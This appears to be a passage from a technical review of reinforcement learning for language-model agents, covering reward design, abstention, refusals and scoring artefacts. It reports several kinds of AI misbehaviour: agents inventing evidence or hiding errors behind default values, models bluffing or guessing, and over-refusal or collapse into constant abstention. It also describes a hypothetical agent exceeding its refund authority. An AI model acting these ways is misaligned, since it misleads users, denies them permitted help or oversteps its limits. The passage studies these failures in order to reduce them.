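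Memory limits may also explain the repeated commands. When the conversation became too long for the model, their program shortened it and put the list of earlier commands into the first message. If the shortened version leaves out the results, the model can see them again only by rerunning the commands, so the repetition would be a reasonable response to missing information rather than a habit. Repeating the test with the full outputs available would help settle this.

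### Finishing the work despite an error

An agent can stop too early and still deliver a product that looks finished. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations from collections of files. In one case, a model failed to find the measurements it needed in a spreadsheet and wrote the report with invented evidence. The researchers call this kind of behaviour a shortcut.

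They trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on 3,000 tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.5, then with GRPO on another 1,000. During RL, a language model graded each product against a list of requirements, and a missing product received zero. The table gives results on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks:

| | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool steps per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
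| Tool errors per task | 2.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Tasks completed | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| Checked the product afterwards | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Wrote the product despite an unfixed error | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Fixed a numerical error | 60.7% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Left placeholder text in the product | 12.5% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| GDPval score | 32.4% | 45.3% | 51.0% |

The number of errors rose almost sixfold after SFT, mainly because the agent took almost six times as many steps. Errors per step hardly changed, at 43 per cent before training, 42 after SFT and 39 after RL.

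Most of the reduction in shortcuts came from SFT. The share of error episodes in which the model wrote the product anyway fell by 44 points, 39 of them due to SFT. Checking the finished product also came almost entirely from SFT. Claude's demonstrations presumably contained plenty of checking, so the model could copy the habit without having to discover it.

RL contributed more to completing the work. After SFT, the agent worked for more steps but was less likely to deliver anything. RL raised the completion rate above its level before SFT while keeping most of the extra steps. It also reduced how often the agent wrote code that hides an error by substituting a default value, from 4.1 per cent of cases to 0.9 per cent.

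The percentages for unfixed errors are per error episode, not per task, and a model that takes 39 steps gets into many more such episodes than one that takes seven. The share of shortcuts per episode could therefore fall sharply without an equally large fall in the number of flawed reports. Pan and colleagues found that the share of figures in the final products that could be traced to a source rose only from 31 to 39 per cent.

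In both this study and that of Zhang and colleagues, the untrained model stopped after a few steps, SFT made it keep going and make more errors, and RL then removed some of the wasted effort. This division of roles between the two stages is plausible, but it depends on the starting policy. In the longer runs in the study by Raoof and colleagues, for example, RL made an agent more persistent after SFT.

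### How RL can produce repetition

RL can also create loops. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on multi-turn games such as Sokoban. Rewards rose at first, but in many runs the models then settled on a few fixed phrases and ways of reasoning, and performance collapsed, a pattern they named the Echo Trap. The path-finding experiments showed a similar loss of variety, but without the collapse in performance.

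Several warning signs appeared during training. The spread of rewards among rollouts for the same prompt shrank, often well before the average reward fell. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its next words are, also dropped. After a sudden spike in the size of the updates, the run usually did not recover.

Judging from its formula, GRPO can do damage when rewards differ only slightly, because it divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a puzzle game deducts 0.1 points per move, and eight rollouts all fail. Seven score −1.0, and the eighth gives up one move earlier and scores −0.9. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had solved the puzzle. The update then strongly reinforces whatever text came with giving up early.

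*RAGEN* addressed this by training mainly on prompts whose rollouts differed most in reward. It also restored the separate value network that GRPO leaves out, and changed the clipping and the drift penalty. Filtering prompts would remove the example above if other prompts had a larger spread in reward, but it does not teach an agent to escape a loop when every rollout loops until time runs out.

Partial credit can help in that situation. Mehta and colleagues calculate that if an agent solves a task 5 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of groups of eight rollouts give no signal under a pass-or-fail reward. When the reward is the share of checks passed, an agent that satisfies three of twelve requirements gets more than one that satisfies none, so a group gives a signal as long as some rollouts get further than others. Mehta and colleagues also left rollouts that reached the length limit out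 of training, so an agent that looped until the limit was neither punished nor rewarded for it.

### Longer reasoning in place of tool calls

Raoof and colleagues' more successful RL run ended in a different kind of collapse. Training reward rose from 0.47 to a peak of 0.51 near step 35, then fell to about 0.14. In the final phase, the agent wrote much more reasoning and made fewer tool calls, and about 80 per cent of its attempts timed out. The results reported earlier come from a version saved before the collapse.

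Raoof and colleagues suggest that reinforcing longer attempts caused both the gains and the collapse. Many of the training problems were of intermediate difficulty, so working longer on them helped, and RL kept lengthening the attempts until the agent ran out of time. The other training run, on freelance tasks, had steadily rising reward, shorter attempts and no collapse.

This explains why the agent's runs grew longer, but not why training failed to correct them. If a timed-out run gets no reward, the runs that finish should get positive advantages, and the agent should become quicker again. The system trained on rollouts while newer ones were still being generated, so some updates may have used rollouts from an older version of the agent. Repeating the training with a small penalty for each step, or with only fresh rollouts, would show whether either change prevents the collapse.

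Saving an earlier version is a practical fix if someone notices the problem. The average reward changed little while the runs were getting longer, so anyone tracking only the reward would notice late. Tracking timeouts and tool calls as well would probably have revealed the problem sooner.

### What SFT contributes before RL

SFT can supply enough competent behaviour for RL to work with. Raoof and colleagues compared RL with and without it, using Qwen3-8B. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved:

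| | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| RL only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| SFT only | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 |

RL alone made the model better on TBLite, a set of easier terminal tasks, but worse at fixing software bugs. The bug-fixing score of 1.0 does not show whether the agent was looping, giving up or using its tools incorrectly. But the model fixed bugs so rarely at the start that a pass-or-fail reward can have done little to preserve that ability. After SFT, the same model succeeded often enough for RL to improve it further.

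Agents do not always need demonstrations before RL. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had general instruction tuning but no SFT on terminal sessions. With RL alone, its score rose from 10.7 to 53.3 per cent on new tasks similar to those in training. It could already solve some of these tasks before RL. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.0, its score rose only from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent.

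## Abstaining and refusing: when caution is the degenerate strategy

An assistant may be right to answer "I don't know", refuse a request, pass a case to a person or ask for confirmation. This makes degenerate caution harder to spot than a coding agent stopping early, which leaves failing tests, or a bandit player choosing greedily, which loses reward. A tester can't tell from a single reply whether the assistant judged the case or always declines, and has to check whether its caution varies with the chance of an error or the harm an error would do.

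Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which a model gets right 90 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right 20 per cent of the time. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining earns nothing:

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 55 | 45 | 0 | +10 |
| Abstains on half of each kind | 27.5 | 22.5 | 50 | +5 |
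| Abstains on the hard questions | 45 | 5 | 50 | +40 |

The indiscriminate model and the selective one both abstain on 50 per cent of questions. But when the tester makes them answer the questions they skipped, the indiscriminate model gets 55 per cent right and the selective model 20 per cent. Other kinds of caution can be measured similarly, by the share of harmless requests a model refuses, the share of low-risk cases it escalates, and the share of its confirmation requests that change nothing.

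### When answering pays

If a wrong answer costs c points instead of 1, and the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

This is known as Chow's rule, after a paper from 1970.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average reward for answering at p = 0.6 |
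|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

Most of the earlier experiments used a plain right-or-wrong reward, which corresponds to c = 0. With that reward, even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining, which is why RL could turn refusals into guesses in the refund task without any gain in skill.

Asking for confirmation has a different threshold. If asking carries a penalty of d and always resolves the uncertainty, an agent that asks earns 1 − d. This is better than acting immediately when the chance of error exceeds d/(1 + c). With d = 0.1 and c = 3, the agent should ask whenever that chance is above 2.5 per cent, so an agent that asks often is not necessarily too cautious.

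### Two-valued and three-valued rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version had a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The TruthRL version had the three-valued reward with c = 1. They also trained two SFT versions. Plain SFT used only correct answers, while "R-Tuning" replaced the answer with "I don't know" wherever the starting model had failed 256 times out of 256. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on CRAG, with the abstentions calculated as the remainder:

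| | Without documents: right / wrong / abstained | With retrieved documents: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 |
| Plain SFT | 28.9 / 71.1 / 0 | 50.7 / 49.3 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 / 39.5 / 34.7 | 48.4 / 33.1 / 18.5 |
| RL, binary reward | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 |
| RL, three-valued reward | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |

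Without documents, the binary reward made the model less cautious but added almost no skill. Abstentions fell by 15.4 points, while right answers rose by 2.7 and wrong ones by 12.7. A model could get this result by guessing on questions where it used to abstain and being right about one time in six. With documents, the model must also have become better at answering, because right answers rose by more than 7.7 points, the most that answering former abstentions could have added.

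The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half in both settings. Since the two RL versions differ only in the reward, this is good evidence that the reward determined whether the model kept abstaining.

The TruthRL model also abstained more often on harder questions. It abstained on 84.5 per cent of the hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. Selecting questions this way inflates the figure, because it removes correct answers. But the model abstained on only 55 per cent of all the questions it did not get right, so the selection does not seem to explain the whole difference.

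GRPO applies Chow's rule within each group of rollouts. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention 0, an abstention has a positive advantage when the group's average reward is negative. This happens when the share of right answers among the attempted ones is below c/(1 + c). With c = 1 and a group of two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the advantages are +1.60 for each right answer, −0.73 for each wrong one and +0.44 for the abstention. GRPO reinforces abstention here because wrong answers outnumber right ones, although Wei and colleagues describe any group with a right answer as discouraging it.

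They also varied the reward for abstaining. A reward of a moves the threshold to (a + c)/(1 + c):

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but they rank the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which scores an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 points to 49.2.

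SFT produced the most extreme caution in the study. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the starting model solved 83.0 per cent. The R-Tuning model, which was trained with SFT, abstained on 91.3 per cent of the problems and solved only 2.4 per cent, while the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7 per cent and solved 84.6 per cent.

But the plain SFT model, which had never learned to say "I don't know", solved only 16.3 per cent. Training on short factual answers had probably taught both SFT models to answer without working the problem out. If so, the R-Tuning model's abstentions were justified, and the bad habit was answering without doing the work. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a milder form of R-Tuning, which keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so this result may not apply to the method in general. The comparison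 also lacks an RL run that starts from the R-Tuning model, which would directly test whether RL removes a habit of abstaining that SFT created.

### Penalties that silence the model

A penalty for errors can also make a model too cautious. With a penalty of c = 3, a model that answers everything and is right 60 per cent of the time earns −0.6 on average, while one that answers nothing earns 0. The quickest way for the model to improve its reward is to become more reluctant to answer in general, including on questions it nearly always gets right.

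Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that abstention can increase until a model abstains on almost everything. If s is the probability of answering and m is the average reward for an answer, the expected reward is sm. Its gradient with respect to the logit of answering is s(1 − s)m. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1 per cent of the time, so even questions worth answering then barely raise the probability of answering. The same factor weakens the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The collapse looks like progress during training because the average reward rises from −0.6 towards 0.

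The proof covers simplified models in which all questions share one limited confidence signal. It does not cover ordinary transformers, so the experiments matter more for practice. Within ten training steps, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model later began answering again.

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty c is 1 or 3. Once answers become rare, the effective threshold is therefore 50 per cent for any penalty.

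Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, saw a similar collapse on grade-school mathematics when they rewarded the model for saying "I don't know". Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 70 per cent of the time when it answered, so training should on average favour answering as long as the reward for abstaining is less than 70 per cent of the reward for a right answer. No run below that threshold collapsed. When the reward for abstaining was far enough above it, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems. A model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering the ones it found easy.

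Other methods from 2026 adjust the reward for abstaining during training. In *TIAR* (2026), it falls from +1 when every attempt at a question fails, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed. *TIAR* criticises TruthRL for its fixed threshold of 50 per cent but keeps the same threshold, because abstaining and answering still earn the same average reward when half the attempts succeed. The change only strengthens the incentive on both sides of the threshold. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for abstaining that is higher on questions where the agent is less likely to succeed. It lowers that reward when the current batch has too many refusals and raises it when there are too few, which targets the collapse more directly.

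### Stated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and state its confidence, then withholding low-confidence answers after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed a suitable reward, called RLCR. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

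The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which peaks at p² when q = p. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets zero reward, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

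| | HotpotQA, right | Calibration error | Six other question sets, right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error matches the share of wrong answers, at 37 per cent on HotpotQA and 46 per cent elsewhere, so the model must have reported near-certainty in almost every answer. This habit is as fixed as always abstaining, although Damani and colleagues had not trained this model to report its confidence before they tested it.

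RLCR's error rate on HotpotQA was slightly higher, at 37.9 per cent against 37.0. The study's main results include no abstention rates because the models always answer. A developer can make them abstain by withholding answers whose confidence is below c/(1 + c), and can change c without retraining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes the related point that each fixed penalty gives a model only one trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions it answers. On unfamiliar questions, however, a calibration error of 0.21 would put many answers on the wrong side of any confidence threshold.

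The result may not be easy to reproduce. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several lightly tuned runs that trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with an RLCR-style reward. In the longest run, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy ranged from 69 to 81 per cent. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such training can learn only from confidence values the model already produces, so if all the rollouts for a question state 90 per cent, RL has no lower figure to reinforce.

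These methods also deal with single answers. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier RL work on confidence did not train agents to predict whether they would complete a long task.

### From refusals to safe completions

Refusing differs from abstaining because the danger lies in what the user might do with a correct answer. OpenAI previously trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model provides technical details about igniting fireworks material when the request reads like an engineering exercise, but refuses when the wording is slightly more suspicious. Whether the model refuses therefore depends on the phrasing, although the information and the risk are much the same.

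The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. For example, a bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.1, while a general overview that scores 1 and 0.6 gets 0.6. Refusing is therefore best only when no safe reply would help more. A reply that gives dangerous instructions scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. But a slightly unsafe reply that scores 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets 0.72, more than the overview, so multiplying the scores does not strictly enforce safety.

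To test the method, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 user prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless:

| | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
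| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. The matched pair is the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

In a model-graded test of about 9,000 prompts, safe completions raised helpfulness most for malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on this scale, so adding an explanation or a warning is enough to raise the score. The gains were small for harmless requests, where needless refusals would matter most. On 620 biology prompts, some of which were harmless but looked dangerous, safety was unchanged and helpfulness rose by about half a point. This average combines harmless and dangerous prompts, so it does not measure how many needless refusals disappeared.

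The experiment doesn't show that RL caused the change either. The safe-completion model was also trained on different SFT examples, which taught it to choose between a full answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with an alternative. Training a model with the new SFT examples and the old RL reward would separate the effects of the two stages.

### A clinical agent with gaps in its demonstrations

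An agent that gathers information can be too cautious and ask too much, or too bold and decide too soon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied both errors with simulated patients. Their agent, based on the 4-billion-parameter medical model MedGemma, asks about one finding at a time and then chooses an action. The reward depends on how well the action suits the patient's hidden risk, and each question reduces it by 0.03. Because they wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible strategy.

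They fine-tuned one model on diagnostic dialogues that included only 30 per cent of the usual high-risk examples. They then tried two RL methods. One gave extra credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's risk. The other trained asking and deciding separately. In the table, a case counts as "near-optimal" if at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward:

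| 200 test cases, 14 of them high-risk | SFT with few high-risk examples | RL with credit for questions | RL with asking and deciding separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, all cases | 0.337 | 0.236 | 0.292 |
| Average reward, high-risk cases | −0.285 | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Near-optimal, high-risk cases | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Near-optimal, benign cases | 92% | 45% | 16% |
| Questions per case | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

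Both methods made the agent's typical decision on high-risk patients less harmful but made its best decisions rarer. Neither made up for the gap in the demonstrations. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk example, the SFT model never chose emergency treatment, so RL had no instances of that choice to reinforce.

They did not try an outcome-only reward on this model, but they did for medication refills, starting from a model that had learned ordinary protocols through SFT. After RL, questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3 per case and the average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the average reward on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. RL reduced the SFT model's over-caution, which had led it to ask too many questions about benign cases, but also removed questions that the high-risk patients needed. Adding a reward for informative questions hardly changed this. These are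 single runs with few high-risk cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The study defines "unsupported escalation" as choosing an urgent action without gathering the evidence for it, but its main results don't report how often this happens. The closest measure is the fall in near-optimal benign cases, which also reflects other errors. For example, an agent that makes the right decision after two needless questions loses 0.06, enough to miss the near-optimal range. The share of benign patients who received urgent treatment would be a more direct measure.

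### Guessing, acting without authority, and the role of RL

Less caution is an improvement only if the agent still holds back where it should. The binary reward in *TruthRL* turned most abstentions into wrong answers, and the refill agent stopped asking questions that mattered. An agent can also learn to act outside its authority. Suppose the shop assistant needs a manager for refunds above 50. If the reward checks only that the customer received 50.70, the assistant earns full reward for issuing the refund itself. Chow's rule does not prevent this, because the assistant may be certain of the amount and still lack permission. The reward has to penalise the unauthorised action even when the amount is right. None of the experiments in this section sets such a limit, so they do not measure this risk.

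Bottman and Oblomkov provide a useful control for showing that a reward caused a change. In their logic puzzles, a model could claim without proof that a conclusion follows, for a fixed reward, or deny it and show its working, for a larger reward if a checker accepted the working. The unproved claim is a bluff when the conclusion does not follow. The control rewarded denials at random, with the same average reward as the checker gave at the start of training. At one setting just below the break-even point, they did four training runs with each type of reward. With the checker, the models ended up giving the honest answer on 68 to 85 per cent of the puzzles where the conclusion does not follow. With random rewards, all four collapsed into bluffing. The average rewards were equal at the start, so the difference must come from rewarding better work.

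Rewarding caution too heavily also caused errors. In a similar task with computer programs, a large enough reward for finding bugs led two models to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

To test whether RL removes over-caution left by SFT, an experimenter would take one fine-tuned model that abstains on questions it can answer and train separate copies with the real reward, with a random reward that has the same average, and with rejection fine-tuning. Before and after training, the experimenter would also make each copy answer every question, to see which ones it gets right when it can't abstain. RL has removed over-caution if abstentions decrease mainly on questions the model could already answer, and only under the real reward. But if they decrease equally on questions it gets wrong, RL has replaced abstaining with guessing.

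## Gains that come from the reward, the format or the grader

A gain is a reward artefact if the score rises because of the reward, the format or the grader while the model does the task no better. Answer format explains part of ProRL's lead on some puzzles and part of GRPO's lead over SFT on MMLU-Pro. Showing that RL taught a model to plan therefore requires ruling out all three as explanations for the gain.

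### Strict and lenient scoring

A strict grader accepts an answer only if it is correct and in the required form, for example between two answer tags. A lenient grader accepts a correct answer anywhere in the response. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and a strict reward, and graded its answers both ways. On one word problem about DVDs, the model worked out the right answer, 7, both before and after RL, but put it between the tags only after RL.

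They also measured the tag rate, the share of outputs in the required form whether right or wrong. If correctness and form are roughly independent, then

$$\text{strict accuracy}\approx\text{lenient accuracy}\times\text{tag rate}$$

which held to within 2.5 percentage points in their tests.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
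| After 600 steps of RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RL, with formatting features turned up | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The strict score more than tripled, while the lenient score barely changed. The published confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would make the gains 15 problems under strict scoring and 4 under lenient scoring. The formula predicts a strict score of 16.4 per cent after RL with both changes, and 14.7 per cent if only the tag rate had changed. Format therefore accounts for almost nine tenths of the predicted rise.

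Du and colleagues examined changes inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the starting model and every saved RL checkpoint, so that each feature kept the same meaning across checkpoints. RL mostly strengthened features for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, new steps and the marks around formulas. It weakened features for the objects and units in a problem. About 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

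They then turned up the features that RL had strengthened in the starting model, without training it (last row of the table). According to the abstract, this recovered around 80 per cent of RL's gain, but in these figures the altered model scored slightly higher than the RL model. Either way, short RL on this small model mainly taught it how to lay out a solution and where to put the answer.

### What longer training added

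Du and colleagues continued RL for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate after it had apparently levelled off. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model, and 98 per cent of outputs followed the required format. The researchers describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

The evidence for a gain beyond formatting is thin. The scores come without a confidence interval, and on 120 problems they would mean 49 correct answers against 36. Two independent samples would differ by at least that much about 8 per cent of the time by chance. Format can also affect the lenient grader's score. When the grader finds no box or tag, it takes the last number in the text, so a model that states the right answer and then mentions another number gets no credit. RL could raise the lenient score by removing those later numbers.

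In a different test, Du and colleagues selected 29 school word problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, judging by its most likely answer each time. They then sampled the starting model 64 times on each problem. It succeeded in 23.5 per cent of single attempts, and solved 78 per cent of the problems within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. RL had made these solutions more reliable, but the starting model could already produce them. The choice of problems favours this result, since one wrong answer from the starting model can put a problem on the list even if that model usually gets it right. GSM8K is also easy, so the test has little bearing on problems that a starting model almost never solves.

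Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is a cheaper way to show a model the expected format. Du and colleagues compared this with RL:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Before RL, with examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After RL | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On GSM8K, the examples recovered nearly all of the gain from RL. On the harder MATH-500, they recovered a little over a third. The rest of the gain there could come from better reasoning, or from a way of working that takes more than a few examples to bring out.

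### The same outputs under different extractors

Most graders include an answer extractor, a short program that finds the answer in the model's text. In October 2026, Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of RL's apparent benefit depends on this program. The method requires no training. Lyu generated answers from published models before and after RL, then scored the same texts with several extractors. For Qwen2.5-7B and 500 multiple-choice science questions, the results were:

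| Where the extractor looks for the answer | Gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the last answer box | +30.6 |
| In a box or an explicit statement such as "the answer is B" | +9.8 |
| In a box first, then for a letter anywhere in the text | +1.0 |
| Only on a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The starting model usually stated its answer in a sentence, while the RL model put it in a box, so an extractor that reads only boxes missed many of the starting model's correct answers. Lyu wrote the extractor used for the 9.8-point figure and acknowledges that it still missed some of those answers.

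Across 46 such comparisons, with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor, so 82 per cent of the gain measured with the public extractors came from format. The share was 77 per cent when language models read the answers without being told which model had written them.

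The 82 per cent figure does not apply to RL in general. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, format explained only about 2 per cent of the gain, with an interval from −18.5 to 19.9 per cent. Before RL, that model already used the box when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and paired the extractors with the benchmarks, so the 82 per cent does not estimate format's share of the gains that developers have published.

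Better answer formatting can raise scores on planning benchmarks that extract an answer from text, just as it can on multiple-choice questions, which rarely require planning. GRPO more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's score on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about actions and plans. Scoring the same outputs with a second extractor would show how much of the rise came from format. Format gains are harder to separate from real improvement in agents, because a malformed tool call achieves nothing. Learning to write valid calls improves the agent's work, though it is not planning.

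### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If RL improves a model by telling it which attempts were right, a reward without that information should teach it nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards and measured the change in accuracy:

| What earned a reward of 1 | MATH-500 (points) | AIME 2024 (points) |
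|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The starting model's most common answer among 64 | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Nothing in particular: half of all attempts, at random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The wrong answers were ones the starting model often gave, so they were at least plausible. The random reward did not depend on the attempts, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 that came from rewarding correct answers.

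Other models responded differently from Qwen2.5-Math. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo2, a fully open model, stayed roughly flat under random and wrong rewards and improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama 3 models improved little under these rewards or became worse. Someone who tested only Qwen2.5-Math could therefore conclude that almost any reward produces a large improvement.

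Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its solutions as Python code, although it could not run the code. Before RL, it did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90 per cent.

Switching to code can explain only part of the gain. The two accuracies and the 65 per cent share give an overall score of 49.4 per cent. If the model had switched to code completely without getting better at either style, it would have reached 60.9 per cent, a rise of 11.5 points, which is about half the gain from the random reward. Even this may overstate the effect of switching, because the model may already have been choosing code for easier problems.

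### How a random reward can favour existing habits

The first version of the study left the mechanism unresolved. In the revised version, published in February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average. Clipping upsets this balance when GRPO makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts.

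With a clipping width of 0.2, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times the old value, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times. Above this band only negative advantages still have an effect, and they push the token back down. Below the band only positive ones do, and they push it back up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through two cases:

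| Old probability | Band | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Pushes from above and below roughly balance |
| 0.85 | 0.68 to 1.02 | Only the upward push remains, since no probability exceeds 1 |

Random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely. Whether a model improves therefore depends on whether its most common habits lead to right answers. A useful habit could be writing code or reciting a memorised solution.

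### Contamination and weak baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that memorised solutions were the main cause of the gains. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of problems newer than the model, Qwen reproduced none. It also answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data.

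They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On calculations with five or ten steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when rewarded for accuracy, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. Unlike MATH-500, however, the new problems require long decimal calculations, with answers such as 8586.00036544592, so a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless on them even if the model had not memorised MATH-500.

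AIME 2025 is a closer comparison, because its competition problems were written after the models' training data ended. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on this test than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The figures are noisy because the test has only 30 problems, but they fit the contamination explanation better than the idea that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning in general.

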